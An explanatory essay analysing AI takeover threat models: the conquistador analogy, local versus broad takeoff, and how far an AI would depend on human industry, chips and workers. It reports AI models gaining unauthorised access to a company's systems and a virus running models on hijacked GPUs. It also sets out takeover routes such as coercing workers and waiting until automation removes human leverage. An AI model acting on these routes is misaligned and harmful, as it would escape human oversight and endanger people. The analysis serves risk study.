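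Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him for a time. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned the following year with a huge army of allies and captured the city. Pizarro also took an emperor hostage, after promising to come in peace. Afonso wanted ports rather than empires, and some of the forces he fought had more cannons than he did.

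Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns were slow, and their armoured men could still be killed. He guesses that they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of this kind of conquest than the people they attacked. An AI that was somewhat better than its rivals at war, persuasion and planning might therefore win without vastly better weapons.

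*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave later that year, described conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking more likely to win than the other claimants, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. In about two years, the force under Cortés grew from 500 to somewhere between 81,000 and 201,000, doubling seven or eight times, or about once every three months. Economic output could hardly grow that fast, but an army can when its recruits are already adults, armed and angry with the government.

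#### What the conquests depended on

The obvious objection is that the Spanish conquests depended on disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to a civil war. By some estimates, the disease killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. It also swept through Mexico before the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption" after readers, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, raised this objection. He later read three long histories and withdrew the limit.

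If the Inca empire had ten million people and lost 90% of them, there would still have been about 6,000 survivors for each of Pizarro's men. But a society that loses most of its people, its ruler and much of its army's leadership in a few years probably loses far more than 90% of its ability to fight. Afonso's conquests are better evidence because plague played no part in them. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his failure to take Aden in 1513 shows the limits of a small force.

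The local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. Roughly 99% of the army in the final assault on Tenochtitlan was native. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looking for allies, so the Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the warriors, were also using the Spanish against an old enemy. The Spanish then governed largely through the existing native rulers for years. Cortés and his 500 men mostly took charge of a rebellion and kept what it won, rather than replacing a civilisation themselves.

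Spain and Portugal also mattered, even though neither fought at anything near full strength. The conquerors brought ships, steel, horses and gunpowder that their societies had spent centuries developing, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations. Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to speak for a powerful king may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get their first audiences. The conquests are therefore examples of one civilisation's outpost beating another civilisation with help from many of that civilisation's own people, rather than of a small group beating a civilisation unaided.

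An AI would also have a civilisation behind it, because it learns from human writing and runs on human hardware. So the precedent gives some support to the idea that a small AI could win, provided it could recruit people. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

The Aztecs had no horses or steel, whereas an AI's opponents would have AIs of their own. This difference is the comparison's greatest weakness and Hanson's strongest point. Spain did much worse in southern Chile, where the Mapuche had time to adapt and had no emperor to capture. They learned to breed horses and fight on horseback, drove the Spanish out of most of their land after 1598 and kept their independence until the 1880s.

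Kokotajlo points out, though, that the conquistadors fought among themselves throughout, which should worry Hanson. Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru, and Afonso captured Malacca against a rival's orders. This infighting did not save the people they invaded, so humans might not be saved by competition between AIs.

### Power through deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a very capable AI would be powerful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it and from spreading those products. As a review in the online law journal Jotwell explains, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion can lag decades behind what the technology can do.

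In one view, a model in a laboratory has no authority over anything and becomes dangerous only when people give it control of money, machines or decisions, which they can refuse to do or later reverse. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram that compares the two positions. People who worry about superintelligence treat greater capability as roughly the same as greater power, so they look for ways to keep control of a powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor look instead at the institutions, incentives and rules that determine whether a system gains power.

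This supports the view that scale comes first, since power that depends on wide adoption builds up slowly and in public. The slow spread of driverless cars is an example.

dkalish replies that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed up adoption. Another reply uses Narayanan's own predictions. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* notes that Narayanan expects chief executives to be able to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI in the not-too-distant future. A company whose managers follow an AI's advice has given it power without installing any new machines. If thousands of companies take advice from copies of the same model, that model has a great deal of influence, even though each company made a separate and sensible decision.

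An AI can also take power that nobody offered it. OpenAI's models, for example, got access to Hugging Face's systems without the company's permission. An AI that steals access doesn't have to wait for people to adopt it, although it still has to find something worth stealing and avoid getting caught.

### Broad automation or a research breakthrough

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to have far greater effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they also think those effects will come from using it on a vast scale. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), they argue against the idea that a data centre full of AI researchers will transform the world by itself.

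Their first argument comes from past growth. Labour productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly a fifth of that, about 0.4 percentage points, to public and private research. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research. Automating ordinary jobs should therefore add more to the economy than automating research alone.

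Researchers' jobs also involve much more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do needed nothing but abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important. They expect AI to take over many routine jobs before it can do all of a scientist's work, so people would already have lived through years of very visible disruption.

The other argument concerns AI research itself, which matters most for a local takeoff. A company with a fixed number of chips might use AI researchers to improve its software, run more researchers on the improved software, and so on. Erdil and Barnett think this would soon stall, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. How soon depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If c is the share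 of research spending that goes on computing at the start, a standard economic model gives this limit on how much faster research can go with unlimited thinking and a fixed amount of computing:

maximum speedup = (1/c)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Suppose computing is half of research spending. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. At that value, research can become only about five times as fast. The limit is twofold at 0.5 and about 500-fold at 0.9, and there is no limit at 1 or above. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. They think a lasting explosion from software alone is unlikely, but a fairly small change in the elasticity could change the answer greatly. Better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would raise the limit.

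The economic argument is incomplete when applied to takeover, because activities that add little to economic growth can still decide who holds power. Military spending, for example, is only about 2.5% of world output. An AI good at cyber attacks and persuasion might be dangerous long before it could run a warehouse.

Broad automation doesn't have to be slow, either. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median estimate was that American economic growth would pass 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more.

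### What has happened since 2025

Hanson's forecasts of timing look poor. In the 2019 interview, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he compared the excitement about AI to earlier booms that had come to little. The mathematical results of 2026 make that comparison hard to defend. But even if AI arrives much sooner than Hanson expected, it could still arrive in more than one place.

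Recent evidence mostly supports Robin Hanson's view that innovations spread. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models that can prove major new theorems, and small open models are not far behind the most advanced ones. Even rumours spread, and one prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. AI systems also depend heavily on other people's work. One contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two men's predictions with later events, observes that the most useful systems learned largely by imitating human experts, and that programs that taught themselves games were the exception.

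AI has not yet given any company a runaway lead in research either. After Owen and Bye's test, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Yudkowsky's side can point out that abilities appear suddenly and that few organisations have them at first. OpenAI produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts with a model that nobody outside the company could use. A handful of companies own a large share of the world's AI chips, so one of them could start a local takeoff from a much stronger position than the small team in Hanson's story. Models' judgement in designing experiments is also improving quickly, by Sherburn's measure.

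A company with OpenAI's share of the chips would need three extra doublings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, which is equivalent to doubling the number of chips every seven and a half months. At that rate, three doublings would take almost two years, and for all that time the company would have to keep its improvements secret while its rivals made none of their own. If AI researchers made software progress five times as fast, three doublings would take less than five months, and rivals have sometimes taken longer than that to catch up.

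## Whether an AI needs its own industry

However fast its software improved, an AI would still run on chips in buildings that people maintain and supply with electricity. Whether that protects humanity depends on what the AI needs industry for:

- To do harm, it needs some way of acting on the physical world, such as the use of a laboratory or control of a power grid.
- To keep running afterwards, it needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts.
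- To expand without people, it needs everything from mines to chip plants, and machines to do all the work in them.

Most arguments about industry concern only one or two of these needs. The argument from long supply chains is about survival and growth, and gives no reason to think that an AI couldn't start a pandemic or cut off a country's electricity. Hanson's doubts about self-sufficiency are mainly about growth. Yudkowsky and Soares try to address all of the needs by arguing that an AI would use human industry until it had its own.

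### Borrowing human machines

The path in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has three stages. Yudkowsky and Soares give no timetable, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Stage | Access the AI needs | Help it needs from people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use human computers | Other people's chips, by permission or theft | Staff who keep the power on, perhaps without knowing what the AI is doing | Hours to days |
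| Direct existing robots and laboratories | Control of the machines, or money to hire them | Technicians, suppliers and drivers | Months to years |
| Become self-sufficient | Mines, power stations and chip plants, or a technology that replaces them | A great deal on the way, none at the end | Years to many decades |

Using other people's computers already works on a small scale. *Import AI 467*, an issue of Clark's newsletter about AI research, describes a prototype virus that runs AI models on the graphics chips of computers it has broken into, and uses the models to find ways into more computers. The owners pay for the electricity and repairs, so an AI that spreads like this needs no industry of its own until somebody notices it.

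Robots are harder to borrow, because most of the more than four million industrial arms in factories are bolted to the floor and repeat one task. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the arms mainly lack good control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so simple hardware can do skilled work under a competent controller. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more doubtful. In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who disagrees with him about most of this, he says that robot hands are still far worse than human ones, and that a robot that breaks down every few days cannot replace a human body that works for decades.

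An AI could also use people to do physical work. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Many drivers and warehouse workers already take instructions from software. Workers could make this difficult for a hostile AI by resigning, asking questions or reporting what they see.

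For the last stage, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation. This shows that it can be done, but it took humans tens of thousands of years. An AI that started with existing factories should be much faster, though how much faster depends on how much of human industry it would have to reproduce.

### Nanotechnology and self-sufficiency

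In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether an AI needs its own industry. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked whether advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, could free a small group from depending on the world economy.

Yudkowsky began with computers, which never gave one country a lasting lead over the rest. A software company buys its chips and electricity from others, so it cannot improve either itself. A machine that made its own parts and solar cells would have "swallowed" its supply chain, and its owners could put every improvement straight into the next machine. He thought nobody could take over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because nobody then could make more of its chips, but that someone might with a nanotechnology factory that had a library of designs.

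Yudkowsky also gave reasons for doubt. A factory might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside, so rival countries could approach full self-copying at about the same time. A group that achieved it a week early would still have to design and debug weapons, or some other means of governing. So he was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with nobody far ahead. But he thought a race becomes less stable as each competitor makes more of what it needs, because a small lead then grows faster.

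Hanson answered with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), in which he argued that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. His examples were space colonies, all-purpose home factories and a small group that suddenly outgrows the world. Hardly anyone wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, though it would be easier to build than one in space. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. In a later post, quoted in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, Hanson wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production" and noted that computing was becoming less local.

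Hanson accepted in *Dreams of Autarky* that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but argued that people will not give up trade because it makes them richer. This is a good prediction about companies and colonies, but a weaker one about an AI in conflict with its trading partners. Countries put up with expensive substitutes when an enemy cuts off their supplies. After Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in the Second World War, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), replacing this one material took four years, even with huge government spending.

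Hanson also observed in 1999 that a fully automatic factory would need far better AI than anyone had. A superintelligence would remove that obstacle, but the factory would still need ore, energy and time.

### Making chips and keeping them running

Chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. One small district in North Carolina supplies most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles that manufacturers melt silicon in. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. A chip plant then spends about three months building circuits on each wafer, in more than a thousand steps. To make the most advanced chips, the plant needs machines from ASML, each with over 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.

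Seizing all these plants would not be enough to run them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. TSMC's experience in Arizona gives him some support. The Taiwanese company took more than three years to get its first plant there from groundbreaking to production, and it sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help.

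Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge by then, because automating chip plants is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The first claim is plausible, but it relies on the industry's own staff teaching the AI over several years. The second depends on how quickly the AI could learn from mistakes when a single batch of wafers takes months to make.

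Keeping existing chips running would be much easier than making new ones. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training roughly 200 times in 54 days. That is about one fault a year for every 12 chips. At that rate, even if every fault had destroyed a chip, half the chips would still have worked after eight years.

If everyone died tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks. Gas power stations burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough diesel for a day or two. An AI could prepare a few sites with solar panels, batteries and spare parts, which might keep it running without people for years, but it could not grow.

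Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra uses the term, would also have to be able to grow. In January 2026 she thought it might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots, but Cotra also thinks superintelligent AIs might not need robots if they invent tiny machines that reproduce like bacteria.

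### NASA's seed factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble them into more machines, all on solar power.

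The team assumed that a seed could make its own weight in machinery in one working year, after a year to set itself up. If every factory builds its own copy, the number after T working years is:

N = 2^(T − 1)

Factories that cooperate on each copy grow faster, because new machines start work sooner. With perfect cooperation, N factories finish the next one in 1/N of a year, so the number grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling:

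T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

After 18 working years, simple doubling gives about 131,000 factories, which make 13 million tons of machinery a year. Perfect cooperation gives 37 million factories and 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the study's estimate of the output of all human industry. The study counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness half the time, so the 18 working years would take 36 calendar years.

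This growth requires closure, meaning the factory can make everything it is made of. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was achievable. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If each 100-ton copy needs five tons of these parts, 131,000 copies need about 655,000 tons, and the factories can't keep multiplying if deliveries stop.

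The last few percent are hard because each new part may need new machines, which have new parts of their own. Suppose that making each kind of part requires r further kinds on average. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. If r is below 1, a factory that starts with P kinds of parts ends up with:

P / (1 − r)

A factory with 1,000 kinds of parts would need 10,000 if r is 0.9 and 100,000 if r is 0.99. A small error in r therefore greatly changes the estimated size of the factory. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

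*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team aimed to include everything, even a chip plant, which would weigh only seven tons. But that plant was for the chips of 1980. Just one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines weighs more than the entire seed. An AI could use simpler chips, but it would run far more slowly on them.

The idea of robots building robots is also old in ordinary industry. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising. The company planned to use less than a tenth of the usual workforce within five years. Plants like this did not cause explosive growth, because people still made most of the parts, built the factories and decided how many robots to buy.

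### How fast an automated economy could double

Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI could do all human work. He takes the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment each one owns, and applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With American production methods from 2017, he gets a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years when construction delays are included.

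Growth is so much slower today partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and partly because many extra factories would have no workers. An economy that could build its own workers would not have the second problem. It would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output, and in nearly two years if it gave up fossil fuels.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because power stations need so much equipment. He also thinks the last few human tasks would barely matter. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

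This is a good answer to economists who think that a few jobs that are hard to automate would prevent rapid growth. But it does not help an AI that wants to get rid of people, because an economy can grow 20 times larger while humans do 5% of the tasks, and still stop if all the humans die.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by the British research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar figure. It estimates that robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that much more advanced machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. It also estimates that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots did, successive doublings would take 12 months, six months, three months and so on, and the first ten would take about two years.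 If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the first ten would take seven and a half years.

A reader objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself in weeks, because making each copy takes energy. Today's solar panels need about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran on them could hardly double that fast, however clever its managers were.

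Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects an even faster change, with superintelligent systems creating a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. For comparison, Denain and Rivière note that Ford took eight to ten months to convert one Kentucky plant from petrol cars to electric ones, even though the plant was still making cars and had experienced workers and suppliers.

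### From today's robots to a full workforce

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently do the work that sustains AI. Suppose the number is 30 million, and that replacing each person would take one capable humanoid robot.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. If it had always grown at that rate, the total by the end of 2025 was about 21,000. The number of doublings needed is:

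log₂(30,000,000 / 21,000) ≈ 10.5

The answer does not change very much if Cotra's guess is wrong:

| Robots needed | Doublings | Years if the stock doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 10 million | 8.9 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 30 million | 10.5 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 100 million | 12.2 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 24 |

A robot that worked day and night could do the work of about four people, which would save two doublings. Other kinds of robot would help too, and the number of industrial arms alone is only about three doublings short of 30 million. But today's humanoids can do little useful work, so the calculation assumes they will become much more capable. It also leaves out wear. A workforce of 30 million robots would need six million replacements a year if each robot lasted five years, and 30 million if each lasted one.

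The recent six-month doubling time probably won't last. Humanoids need precision gearboxes, and current production of suitable gearboxes would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At ten million a year, the stock would reach 30 million around 2033.

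That estimate assumes human managers and workers, and leaves out any help from the robots. So an AI might not have to build its own workforce in secret, because it could wait for companies to build one for their customers and then try to take control of it.

### Would an AI destroy what it depends on?

If an AI needs people to keep its power on, killing them all would also shut down the AI. Cotra accepts this and says that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone. This is a good reason to think that a competent AI with long-term goals would not cause human extinction soon after it first became able to.

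An AI's dependence on people is less reassuring if the AI misjudges how much it needs them or does not care about its own survival afterwards. An AI might also do enormous damage while leaving enough workers alive to keep it running.

An AI that depends on human workers could still take control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did essential physical work for them. Human rulers have always depended on the people who grow their food, yet many have governed by force for decades. An AI that needed 30 million workers would need less than 1% of the world's workforce. It could pay them well, threaten them, or let them believe they worked for an ordinary company.

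An AI's dependence on people does give them some power over it. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Workers who ran the power stations could shut down an AI in a day if enough of them acted together and the AI had no one to replace them. Specialists at chip plants would be harder to replace, but a strike by them would only stop the supply of new chips, and existing chips would keep running.

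This power shrinks as companies automate. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to replace human work in their own supply chain as fast as they can, because automation makes production faster and cheaper. An AI that could wait would become less dependent on people every year without doing anything suspicious, though waiting would also give people time to discover its intentions or replace it with another model.

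Cotra therefore wants researchers to map every stage of AI production and track how many people it still needs. She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal. An AI would need something like a government to control a million workers, but if it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce people into the work.
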